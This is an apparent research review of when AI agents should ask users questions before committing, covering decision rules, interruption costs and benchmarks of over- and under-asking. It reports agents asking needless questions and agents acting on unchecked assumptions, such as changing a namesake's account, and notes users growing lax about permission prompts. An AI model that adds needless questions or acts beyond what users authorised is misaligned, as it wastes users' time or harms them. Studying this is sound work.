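Pr(A) is the probability of booking the first hotel, and σ converts any number into a probability. The term c measures the model's tendency to pick the first option, and f gives the effect of price. The other features are in x, and γ contains the model's weight on each of them. Because every pair appears in both orders, the estimate can separate a preference for the first position from a preference for the hotel.

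Five of the 28 models chose the first hotel listed in 88% to 100% of cases, regardless of price. All five are small models that anyone can download, with at most about 8 billion parameters. Whoever controls the order of the list largely decides which hotel these models book.

The other 23 models' choices did depend on the hotels, but the models chose differently. One task offered a three-star hotel at $148 with a review score of 8.0 and a four-star hotel at $281 with a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper hotel, while Phi-4 Mini and DeepSeek-R1 7B chose the more expensive one. Across the same set of tasks, GPT-5.4 paid an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini paid $393.

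Kireyev also worked out what each model would pay for one more point of review score. If a model responds to percentage changes in price, this amount is its weight on reviews divided by its weight on price, times the price of a typical room. For GPT-5.4 the ratio is about 0.43, so at 250 dollars a night one point is worth 107 dollars. For GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version of the same model, one point is worth 500 dollars. Published estimates for human travellers range from zero to about 61 dollars a point. Those studies measured somewhat different things and no people did the PriceBench tasks, but the gap gives some reason to doubt that the models' defaults match ordinary guests' preferences.

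More capable models chose more consistently. Across 18 models, a general index of capability correlated at 0.63 with how well a hotel's features predicted the model's choices, but it had no clear relationship with how the model weighed price against quality. A stronger model therefore applies its own trade-off more reliably, but there is no evidence here that this trade-off is closer to the user's.

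The models could not ask questions because the prompt required a single-letter reply. As in the programming studies, there was no user whose wishes they could get wrong. But the difference of 146 dollars a night between the models that chose the cheapest and the most expensive hotels suggests how much can depend on a preference that a user could state in a few words. The test covers single decisions about hotels, and an agent that searches over many steps might behave differently. Small changes to the prompt also altered the amounts. When Phi-4 Mini had to write out its reasoning first, the value it put on a review point fell from 1,020 dollars to 147.

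### Staying with the first partner

Agents that pass work to other agents also have to choose which one to use. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model pass 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to one of two peers. Peer A answered correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50%, but the model did not know this. Before each choice, it saw how often it had used each peer and how often that peer had been right. The prompt also pointed out that a peer with few attempts might deserve more of them. They ran the experiment 30 times each with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

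All three models tended to settle on one of the two peers within the first few rounds and keep choosing it, and in some runs that peer was the worse one. They also did this when the peers were equally good, where it does no harm.

For comparison, Choi and colleagues used a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives each peer i a score and picks the higher:

score = (share of correct answers so far) + √(ln t / nᵢ)

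Here t is the round number and nᵢ is how often the method has used that peer. The second term is a bonus for peers with few trials. Suppose that by round 10 peer A has 5 correct answers out of 8 and peer B has 1 out of 2. A scores 0.63 + 0.54 = 1.17 and B scores 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57, so the method tries B again. The models go by the success rates, so they would tend to stay with A.

Settling on the wrong peer here meant only about 5 fewer correct answers out of 50. Fifty rounds are too few to tell 60% from 50% with any confidence. After 25 tries of each peer, chance alone would typically shift the difference between them by about 14 percentage points. So it is a mistake to stop comparing the peers after a few rounds, but not necessarily to end on the worse one.

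No round in this experiment built on an earlier one, and the models could have switched peers at any time without penalty, but they behaved as if they were locked in. If an agent had the same habit with a database host, the choice would become harder to reverse the longer it stayed.

The habit seems partly fixable. In a further test with Qwen2.5-7B and peers that were right 60% and 40% of the time, the model ended up mostly using the worse peer in half the runs. Putting the upper confidence bound (UCB) formula in the prompt cut this to 23%, and giving the model scores calculated by a separate program cut it to zero. Reminders alone do less. In a larger experiment on science questions, GPT-5 chose the same peer in 294 of 297 interactions, even though the prompt told agents to balance trying new peers with using good ones.

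The prompt included the instruction "you must pick a peer", so again the agent had no one to ask. Asking would not have helped much either, because a user is unlikely to know which of two agents is better at arithmetic. Trying both would show this. The coffee company's agent could test two charting services the same way, by loading one week of orders into a free trial of each before it builds anything in either.

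### Why a settled agent is not necessarily wrong

An agent's text may not reveal when it has settled on a course. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of this in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent each piece of text. In Llama-3.1-70B, the main model they studied, each list has 8,192 numbers.

They gave an agent 100 questions that required it to search for documents, and ran each question 10 times with some randomness in the model's choices. At each step they compared the hidden states of every pair of runs:

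similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Ten runs give up to 45 pairs to compare, and high similarity means the runs have reached much the same internal state. The researchers then checked whether those runs also behaved alike, mainly by measuring how much the number of steps varied between them.

Questions whose runs had more similar hidden states at the fourth step also had less varied runs. The correlation was −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation between questions. Much of this correlation arose because runs that had found the same documents had similar hidden states and also behaved similarly. When Mehta and Datta accounted for the overlap between documents, the correlation almost disappeared. It was also absent on the harder half of the questions.

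The measure compares runs with each other, not with the right answer, so ten runs that make the same mistake will match as closely as ten correct ones. Average similarity was 0.90 on 62 questions that the agent nearly always got right, and 0.93 on another 21 where it kept giving much the same wrong answer. The scores for the two groups overlapped so much that the difference could easily be chance.

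An intervention gave a similar result. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy made its runs 28% less varied than adding filler text of the same length did, but accuracy stayed about the same. Mehta and Datta call a commitment premature only if it keeps the agent from using evidence that would have changed its course, and they did not observe that directly. Their agent could only search, retrieve and finish, and the questions had factual answers, so this experiment can't show an agent asking the user too rarely either.

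The method might still help decide when an agent should check in. With three partial runs per question, Mehta and Datta could predict fairly well which questions would produce varied behaviour. If three runs of the coffee company's task favour three different database hosts, the request probably doesn't determine the choice, and the agent has good reason to ask the owner. The runs would have to stop before any of them opened an account. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the agent can proceed without asking, because it could choose the same host in ten runs out of ten even if that host broke a promise the owner had made to her customers.

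## What a question is worth before a commitment

A question improves the outcome only when the agent would otherwise have chosen wrongly and the answer corrects the choice. The agent can't know beforehand whether that will happen, so it has to compare the outcome it can expect on average with an answer to the outcome it can expect without one. The difference is the value of information, and the agent should ask when that value is greater than the burden of asking.

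### The decision rule

The decision analyst Ronald Howard showed how to calculate the value of information in *Information Value Theory* (1966). In his example, a construction company is bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, and someone can reveal the lowest rival bid. Without that information, the company has to choose a bid that balances the chance of winning against the profit. If it knows the rival bid, it can bid just below it, or stay out if the job would lose money at that price. The most the company should pay for the information is the average increase in profit from having it.

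In general terms,

VOI = E_y[max_a E(U | a, y)] − max_a E(U | a)

where U is how good the outcome is, a is an action and y is an answer. The first term takes the best action for each possible answer and averages the results over the answers, weighted by how likely each one is. The second term is the value of the best action without an answer. If every possible answer leads to the same action, the two terms are equal and the question is worth nothing, however unsure the agent is. An agent that will use the coffee company's existing database whatever the owner's budget has no reason to ask about the budget.

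For a commitment, the formula reduces to something simpler. Let p be the chance that the agent's preferred choice is wrong, R the cost of reversing it, and q the cost of the question. Going ahead loses pR on average. If the user's answer is always right and comes before the commitment, asking removes that loss and costs q. So the agent should ask when

p × R > q

CASEL rates tool calls by the same product of probability and consequence. R is the work needed to reverse the choice at the time someone is likely to notice the mistake. Changing a database host, for example, may take 36 actions by then instead of one. If the user would rather live with the wrong choice than change it, R is the harm of living with it.

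If an agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong and asking a question costs 10 dollars, it should ask when reversing the choice would cost more than about 33 dollars. At a reversal cost of 20 dollars, the expected loss is 6 dollars and the agent should go ahead, but at 2,000 dollars, the expected loss is 600 dollars and it should ask. The agent is equally unsure in both cases, so a rule based only on its confidence would treat them alike.

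The owner can also answer wrongly. If she picks the wrong one of two options 10% of the time, asking lowers the chance of a mistake from 30% to 10%, so the question is worth 400 dollars instead of 600. If she is wrong 30% of the time, her answer is no better than the agent's guess, so the question is worth nothing.

### How a flexible choice partly replaces a question

Suppose the coffee company needs a service that forecasts how much coffee to roast. It costs $960 a year with no refund, or $100 a month. There is a 30% chance the owner will stop using it after two months, perhaps because she hands the roasting to another firm.

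| What the agent does | Cost if she stays (70%) | Cost if she leaves (30%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the annual plan without asking | $960 | $960 | $960 |
| Takes the monthly plan without asking | $1,200 | $200 | $900 |
| Asks, then picks the cheaper plan | $960 | $200 | $732 |

Without an answer, the monthly plan is better, with an expected cost of 900 dollars. A reliable answer lowers the expected cost to 732 dollars, so the question is worth 168 dollars. It is worth 228 dollars to an agent that would otherwise have bought the annual plan, but that agent could save 60 of those dollars by choosing the monthly plan without asking.

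The owner's answer is useful only because the agent can choose between two plans. If the supplier sold only the annual plan and the owner needed the forecasts straight away, the agent would buy that plan whatever she said.

An agent could do better still by starting with the monthly plan and switching to the annual one in month three if the owner is still using the service. Ten of the annual plan's twelve months then fall in the first year, and provided she also uses the other two, only those ten count toward that year's cost. The first year then costs 1,000 dollars if she stays and 200 if she leaves, or 760 on average, so the question is worth only 28 dollars.

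Economists call the extra worth of a choice that leaves later alternatives open its option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974, using a piece of wild land that someone can either preserve or develop. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Development is irreversible, so developing the land in the first period leaves nothing to decide in the second. Preserving it leaves both uses open, and by the second period the decision-maker has learned what each would be worth. If B₀ is the later benefit of preserving the land and B₁ that of developing it,

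option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

In the first term, the decision-maker chooses after seeing the benefits, while in the second she has to choose by their averages. Choosing the better use in each case can't do worse on average than choosing one use for all cases, so option value is never negative. This result doesn't depend on her disliking risk.

The monthly plan's expected cost of 900 dollars already includes the value of the option to cancel. If the agent had to decide today whether to pay for months three to twelve, and an owner who stayed would badly miss the forecasts, the agent would have to pay for all ten months, and the monthly plan would cost 1,200 dollars. Being able to cancel later lowers the expected cost to 900, so the option is worth 300 dollars. An agent that overlooks the option compares 1,200 dollars with the annual plan's 960 and buys the annual plan.

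Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their expected values make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are neutral towards risk. Fisher concedes that "generations of benefit/cost analysts", himself included, have done this. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

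Being able to learn and react improves the whole decision by only 60 dollars, not 300, because without the chance to cancel, the agent would have bought the annual plan for 960 dollars. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, draws this distinction between option value and the value of information in the decision as a whole. He adds that some of the conclusions change when the decision-maker can also choose partial development.

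Fisher notes that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime, and that the information has value only if the decision is still open. So when an agent postpones a commitment, someone has to revisit the decision later. If the agent takes the monthly plan, finishes its task and leaves no reminder, the subscription may run all year and cost 1,200 dollars whether or not the owner uses it.

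### Applying the rule to language models

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned Howard's calculation into a procedure a language model can follow during a conversation. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible answers, updates the probabilities as if it had received each one, and estimates the value of the best action it could then take. From this it subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. If the result for the best question is positive, the model asks it and repeats the process with the real answer. Otherwise it acts. The questions are yes-or-no or multiple choice to keep the number of possible answers small.

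The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. In a guessing game, the model had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess earned 1 point. In a medical version, it had to pick one of 15 diseases using real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis earned 10 points. On average, a model that is 80% sure loses 0.2 points by guessing the animal and 2 points by guessing the disease, so a question that lowers the score by half a point can be worth asking only about the disease. The other tasks were to predict which of three flights a user would prefer, given five earlier choices, and to shop online from requests with details such as size or colour removed.

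They compared the procedure with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. Across the 20 combinations they tested, the procedure matched or beat the best alternative in 18. Simply telling the model to ask when needed gave inconsistent results. These are the scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and medical tasks combined, as the cost of a question rises:

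| Cost per question | Value-of-information procedure | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The comparison favours the alternatives, because the researchers tried nine settings and kept the best one for each cost. A developer wouldn't know in advance which setting to use, while the procedure has no threshold to tune. In the last row, though, the procedure did worse than never asking. With accurate probabilities, that shouldn't happen on average, because the procedure asks only when the expected gain is positive. Unless the loss was chance, the model must have overestimated the value of the answers.

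The procedure also values only one question at a time. For example, a second database host might be better only if the owner can spend more than 50 dollars a month and her data must stay in the country. Learning just one of these facts may not change the agent's choice, so each question gets a value of zero, even though the two answers together could change it. An agent that can ask several questions in one message could value them as a set.

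Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free, but someone still has to rate, on the same scale, how bad each mistake is and how bad it is to ask a question. Their tasks came with both numbers. Each task also ended with a single final action, so the harm from a wrong choice didn't grow as later work built on it. To use the method when choosing a database host, an agent would have to forecast that growth and include it in the value of each outcome.

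### How often an agent must ask when mistakes are final

Some mistakes can't be repaired at any price, and for these it is hard to put a number on R. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead studied how often an agent must ask if it is to avoid catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. Their agent faces T situations one after another. In each, it either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action x has a chance μ(x) of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the chance of getting through the whole run is the product of these numbers. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

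regret = Π μ(mentor's action) − Π μ(agent's action)

The paper's first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of situations, T, so that the agent asks in a shrinking share of them, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In the worst case, then, the mentor would certainly have avoided catastrophe and the agent almost certainly causes it.

The proof divides the possible situations into many groups, arranged so that advice about one group reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks too rarely never gets advice about most of the groups, so it has to guess in those situations and is often wrong. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but these risks add up over a long run. With a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each of 5,000 steps, the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 1%.

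The second theorem shows that an agent can bring both its regret and its rate of asking towards zero if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern, which requires that the set of possible patterns not be too complicated. The agent mostly follows patterns that have matched the mentor so far, and asks at random now and then. It also asks whenever a situation is too different from any in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. Gulati and colleagues leave out this theorem when they cite the work as proof that agents must keep asking at a constant rate or risk catastrophe.

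However, the agent asks less often only slowly over time. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on questions over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the limit for a million steps is 100,000 questions, or 10% of steps, when n is 1, and about 72% of steps when n is 10. These limits are for difficult cases, and an agent might manage with fewer questions.

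The first paper covered only avoiding catastrophe, which an agent might achieve by doing very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), extends the positive result to agents that also have to do their job well. In its example, an agent chooses between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent needs a mentor because it can't safely find out which is which by trying them.

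Both papers assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. This is plausible for driving or surgery but less so for preferences, because the owners of two coffee companies could make the same request and want different database hosts. An agent can learn one owner's habits over time, but it may have to start asking again with the next. Most vendor choices also aren't catastrophic, so comparing pR with q is more useful for them than a long-run guarantee.

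### What a question costs the user

The figure of 10 dollars per question is an assumption, equal to ten minutes of a person's time at 60 dollars an hour. Ten minutes might cover reading the question, finding the answer and getting back to other work. Experiments on interruptions give some idea of the burden but haven't measured it in money.

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to answer emails as the personnel manager of a company. In some rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted them by phone or instant message about every two minutes. Excluding time spent on the interruptions, people finished the interrupted rounds faster, in about 20.5 minutes instead of 22.8, and made no more errors. But they rated their stress at over 9 on a 20-point scale, up from 6.9, and their frustration at about 6.5, up from 4.7. The researchers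 suggest that people worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose. Each round was short, so the study can't show whether people could keep this up for a whole day.

Other experiments disagree about what harm interruptions do. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports the reverse, that interruptions made tasks take longer but had no effect on stress. Mark and her colleagues found that people worked at the same speed whether the supervisor asked about personnel or about hot dogs for the company party. *Effects of Instant Messaging Interruptions on Computing Tasks* (2000), however, found that people took longer to deal with irrelevant messages and to get back to work afterwards. An agent's questions concern the user's own project, but she may be busy with something else when they arrive.

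Timing also affects how disruptive an interruption is. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) interrupted 16 people while they edited text, summarised videos and searched the web. Each interruption was a full-screen window in which they had to choose a headline for a news paragraph. The researchers had predicted that the best moments would be between subtasks, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake, and the worst would be during one, such as while typing the correction. Interruptions at the predicted best moments caused 56% less annoyance than those at the predicted worst moments, and 43% less than those at random moments. The sample was small, but the differences in annoyance and frustration were statistically clear.

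People in that experiment had to respond immediately, while an agent's question can stay on the screen until the user reaches a natural break. This makes the interruption less disruptive, but the agent may have to wait longer for an answer.

Asking often can also make each request less useful. Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop could come from differences between testers who saw few prompts and those who saw many. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with that check, so it had an interest in the result.

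Users' settings suggest the same fatigue. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

The rule needs another factor for confirmations. If k is the chance that the user catches a wrong choice when the agent shows it to her, a confirmation is worth p × k × R. Suppose the chance of error (p) is 30% and the reversal cost (R) is 200 dollars. If k is 17%, the confirmation is worth about 10 dollars, which is roughly what it costs. If k is 5%, it is worth only 3 dollars, and the agent should skip it. These catch rates come from dangerous commands, and people may look more carefully at a choice of vendor. But if trivial prompts make users less attentive, each one takes the user's time and also lowers the value of the next check-in.

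### Objections to the rule

The agent estimates the probability p itself, and its estimate may be wrong. Dong and colleagues compared the models' stated confidence in their best guess with how often that guess was correct. The two agreed reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, where mistakes are more serious. Even so, the rule often works with a rough estimate. If a question costs 10 dollars and the agent can say only that p is between 10% and 50%, it should never ask when reversal costs less than 20 dollars and always ask when reversal costs more than 100. The exact probability matters only between those amounts.

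This doesn't help an agent that is badly overconfident. If it puts the chance of error at 0.1% when the true figure is 30%, it calculates an expected loss of $2 on a $2,000 commitment and goes ahead. A developer could replace the agent's estimate with a record of how often users have later changed similar choices.

Valuing a question is harder when the agent doesn't know a choice is open, because it can calculate the value only for possibilities it has thought of. If it picks a database host out of habit, or its search shows one web shop when the company has two, it won't think to ask which to use. It can still estimate the value of a general check-in that isn't prompted by any particular doubt. If users have had to correct 5% of similar plans for reasons the agent didn't foresee, the expected loss on a 2,000-dollar commitment is 100 dollars. Showing the owner the plan is then worth the 10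 dollars it costs if she would catch at least one in ten of these problems. The plan has to list the choices the agent made by default, since she can't object to one she doesn't see. The test by Plaut and colleagues, which is to ask when a situation is unfamiliar, also works without a list of possibilities, but it may miss habitual choices because they are likely to look familiar.

Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer yet. The owner may not have decided whether to hand over the roasting, and if she says there is a 30% chance, the agent has spent 10 dollars to learn what it already believed. If she feels she has to give a definite answer, the agent may buy the annual plan based on a guess. The agent should instead keep the choice open and ask when she will know. Arrow and Fisher had this case in mind. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) calls it "independent learning" because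 the information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does. With the forecasting service, the agent can start with the monthly plan and put the question in the owner's calendar for the end of month two.

The owner may not know whether she trusts the service's forecasts until she has roasted coffee based on them. In that case, neither asking her now nor waiting will help, and a month's subscription is a cheap way to find out.

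The figure of 10 dollars leaves out the cost of waiting for an answer. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) states that an irreversible investment is worth making only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information that waiting would bring. Suppose a 50-dollar discount ends tonight and the owner will not reply until tomorrow. Asking then costs 60 dollars instead of 10, so with a 30% chance of error, it is worthwhile only if reversing the commitment would cost more than 200 dollars.

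An agent can often lose less by waiting if it does other work in the meantime. At the coffee company, 22 of the first 60 steps don't depend on the database host, so the agent could tidy the product names while the owner chooses a host. When the delay itself would do serious harm, the agent may be able to get more time. For example, some airlines will hold a fare for a few days for a fee. The fee is worth paying if the user's answer is likely to arrive in those days and is worth more than the fee and the trouble of asking combined.

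## How often agents ask too much or too little

Under the decision rule, an agent over-asks when a question is more trouble than its answer is worth, and under-asks when it goes ahead without an answer that would have been worth the trouble. To apply the rule to a run, a researcher needs to know how likely the agent was to guess wrong, how hard a wrong guess would be to reverse, and how much trouble the question would cause. Few benchmarks record these, so experimenters use simpler standards. Some deliberately leave a gap in a task and check whether the agent asks about it. Others check whether the agent had grounds for what it assumed. Under-asking is the more common error by these standards, but many of the same agents also ask needless questions. The newest models do much better than those of early 2026, but only when something points to the gap.

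### The look-or-ask standard

Under Zhao and colleagues' look-or-ask standard, an agent may act only when each of its assumptions has been seen to hold, settled by the user, or disclosed in time. The standard ignores how likely an assumption is to be false, so an agent about to cancel Sophia Silva's flight must rule out a second Sophia Silva, however rare namesakes are. That is strict, but it suits acts that nobody can undo. For a reversible act, such as naming a report, telling the owner is enough.

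Some questions are also needless by this standard. If a search that lists every match returns only one reservation, an agent that asks the user which reservation she means is wasting her time.

The 36 earlier agents in the experiments asked both too little and too much. They often went ahead despite signs of a second matching record. When the search showed just one match, they went ahead in only 80% of runs, and some of them often asked the user.

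All the agents had worked from a prompt that gave only their role, such as travel assistant. Zhao and colleagues then added an instruction to act only within what the user's words authorise, and to ask if several records fit. When the search counted a second record without listing it, the agents now went ahead in 9% of runs, down from 54%. But the instruction also made most of them less likely to act when they should have. Qwen3.5-27B began to ask too much, going ahead in only 5% of the runs with a single record, down from 95%. The instruction worked as intended for gpt-oss-120b, which acted in every run with one record and in none with a counted second one.

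More reasoning helped gpt-oss-120b without any such instruction. It opened the second record in under 10% of runs at low effort and over 90% at high effort. At high effort, it almost never acted when two records matched, but still acted nearly every time when only one did.

The three newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, which Zhao and colleagues tested in October 2026, always opened a counted second record before holding back. They still went ahead in 96% to 100% of runs with a single record, so on this part of the test they made neither error. Their weakness was the search that returns only the first match, and there a warning helped most when it stood in the search result itself:

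| Where the agent could learn that the search returns only the first match | Newest models went ahead |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 93% to 100% |
| In the tool's description | 38% to 81% |
| In a note beside the result | 3% to 14% |

With the note, the newest models held back about as often when only one record existed. Their questions were unnecessary in those cases, but the models couldn't have known that because the tool hides part of its results, so they were right to ask by the look-or-ask standard.

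The user's own words can also mislead an agent. In one set of tasks, the user asked for something like deactivating Maria Gonzalez's account because she had no projects, when the record showed one. The 27 earlier agents that reliably acted when such a statement was true went ahead 28% of the time when it was false, compared with 67% when the user said nothing about projects. A claim seems to give the agent something to check. But when the user wrongly said that only one reservation existed, 18 comparable agents went ahead in 78% of runs, up from 65%. Agents checked statements about the record they were looking at but mostly trusted statements about other records.

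Zhao and colleagues tested customer service agents on a retail benchmark in which they gave customers a namesake with the same postal code. When the look-up returned the namesake first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers prevented these errors with a look-up that required the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. The agents then completed 66.5% of the tasks, about as many as when there was no namesake.

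Asking a question helps only if the answer lets the agent distinguish between the possibilities. The two newest models made 14 account changes after telling the customer they were unsure which account to change. Ten of these changes followed an answer that fit both accounts, and none followed an answer that fit only one.

### Removing information from complete requests

In those tasks the request looks complete and the gap lies in the records. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took the opposite route and deleted information from requests that had been complete. First, a language model splits a request into separate pieces of information and gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. One is for how surely the task fails without the piece (criticality), and the other is for how easily an agent could guess it (guessability). The two give a priority for removal:

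priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

If the coffee company's request had named the web shop's orders as the data source, that piece might score 1 for criticality and 0.5 for guessability, giving it a priority of 0.5. Pu and colleagues then delete one or two pieces and have agents attempt the shortened task several times. They class a gap as outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some succeed but the results differ, and benign if the agent reliably succeeds. They discard cases where the deletion has created another valid task. For instance, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", which an agent can complete without asking anything.

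This produced 285 tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many tools, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software. Pu and colleagues ran five models from late 2025, three times per task, with and without a tool for asking a simulated user. Each cell below gives the share of runs in which the model asked, the gain in pass@3 from having the tool, in percentage points, and in brackets the gain per question:

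| Model | Tool use | Office work | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, +32 (0.07) | 87%, +6.5 (0.04) | 81%, +22 (0.08) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73%, +31 (0.15) | 48%, +7.1 (0.08) | no result |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%, +32 (0.17) | 79%, +5.9 (0.04) | 11%, 0 (0) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63%, +26 (0.16) | 18%, +4.8 (0.24) | 12%, +4 (0.06) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%, +21 (0.15) | 32%, +4.2 (0.10) | 0%, −1 (0) |

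For example, Sonnet 4.5's 186 questions on the tool-use tasks raised its pass@3 by 32 points, or 0.17 points each. (For Gemini 3 Pro on tool use, a breakdown by type of gap gives a gain of 31 points instead of 26.)

GPT-5.2 asked some needless questions. A fifth of the tool-use tasks had benign gaps, where the missing detail made no difference, and the model skipped asking in only 3% of all runs. Even if all of those runs were on benign tasks, it asked in at least 85% of the benign runs. Yet on software repair, the same habit raised its score from 69% to 91%, while the models that rarely asked gained little or nothing.

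Gain per question is a poor guide to which model asks best. It is an average, so it falls whenever a model adds a question that is less useful than its average question, even if the added question is well worth asking. It can also depend on only a few tasks. The highest value in the table, 0.24 for Gemini 3 Pro on office work, comes from about four more solved tasks out of 85.

Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in only 11% of the software repairs, although trial runs had classed 31% of the missing details as outcome-critical. This may not be under-asking, because it solved 79% of the tasks without the tool and so must have guessed some details that the agents in the trials had failed to guess. Whether an agent needs to ask about a missing detail therefore depends partly on the agent.

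The four kinds of missing information also differ. These are the results for Opus 4.5 on the tool-use tasks:

| What the request lacked | Solved without asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: what to produce, or what counts as finished | 42% | +31 |
| Constraint: limits, thresholds or methods | 37% | +41 |
| Input: which data, file or system to use | 41% | +43 |
| Context: business knowledge, jargon or recipients | 92% | 0 |

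Judging by its percentages, the context group probably had only about a dozen tasks, so its easy results may not generalise. Constraints and inputs gave the largest gains. At the coffee company, the constraint is the spending limit and the input is the choice of records. Both affect which database host and charting service the agent should pick.

Pu and colleagues also tried replacing a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file", instead of deleting it. This could be harder for agents. They often made a confident wrong guess, whereas a missing detail might have prompted them to ask a question.

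### Telling the agent how busy the user is

If agents weighed the cost of a question, they would ask less when the user's time is scarcer. Pu and colleagues tested this with Sonnet 4.5 on the tool-use tasks by adding a sentence or two about the user to the prompt:

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Present and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
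| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 points |

The differences between the rows show the value of an extra question better than the averages do. The model asked 62 more questions when the prompt didn't mention the user's availability than when it described the user as busy, and it scored 6.6 points higher, or about 0.11 points per extra question. Describing the user as waiting added another 80 questions but only 2.3 points, about 0.03 per question. So the model dropped its less useful questions first. It asked the most questions, 0.99 per run, when the gap was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, and the fewest, 0.22, when the gap was benign and the user was busy.

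However, the prompts included instructions as well as a description of the user. The one for the waiting user included "Do not guess", and the one for the busy user included an instruction to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The test therefore shows that Sonnet 4.5 can follow an instruction about how much to ask. It is weaker evidence that the model would work out for itself how disruptive a question would be, using information such as the owner's calendar.

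A second language model then reviewed only the runs in which an agent had asked something, so its figures understate under-asking, especially for the Gemini models. It found over-asking in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs and under-asking in 21%. The figures were 8% and 31% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 22% and 25% for Sonnet 4.5. It also flagged 97% of GPT-5.2's runs for poorly formed questions. Across the models, the usual problem was bundling several questions into one, which may confuse users but can also spare them a second interruption.

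### Gaps that appear during the work

Trinh and colleagues designed HiL-Bench so that agents discover most gaps only when they explore the files or the database. Each of its 300 tasks has 3 to 5 gaps (3.8 on average). For example, one database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop is. People checked that each gap is realistic and has a single correct answer that agents can't guess or find in the files. A task qualified only if models failed at least 95% of the time when they couldn't ask questions and at least one model succeeded close to 90% of the time when given every answer.

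Under-asking is therefore always fatal in this benchmark. To penalise over-asking as well, Trinh and colleagues score the questions themselves:

precision = questions that concern a real gap / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved by asking / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps, and four of the questions each resolve a different gap. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average of the two would be 44%, but Ask-F1 stays close to the lower figure, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. If the agent had asked five questions and resolved the same four gaps, it would have scored 80%.

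Ask-F1 weights all gaps equally and all questions equally, regardless of what they cost. An agent that asks only one question, about one of the five gaps, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. Its Ask-F1 is 33%, more than twice that of the agent with 50 questions. But suppose each unresolved gap later costs the user $600 and each question costs $10. The 50 questions then save her a net $1,900, while the single question saves a net $590. Few people would put up with 50 questions, but low precision can be worth accepting for expensive commitments.

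Trinh and colleagues tested four models from early 2026. The first two columns of results are pass@3:

| Task and model | All information given | Has to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
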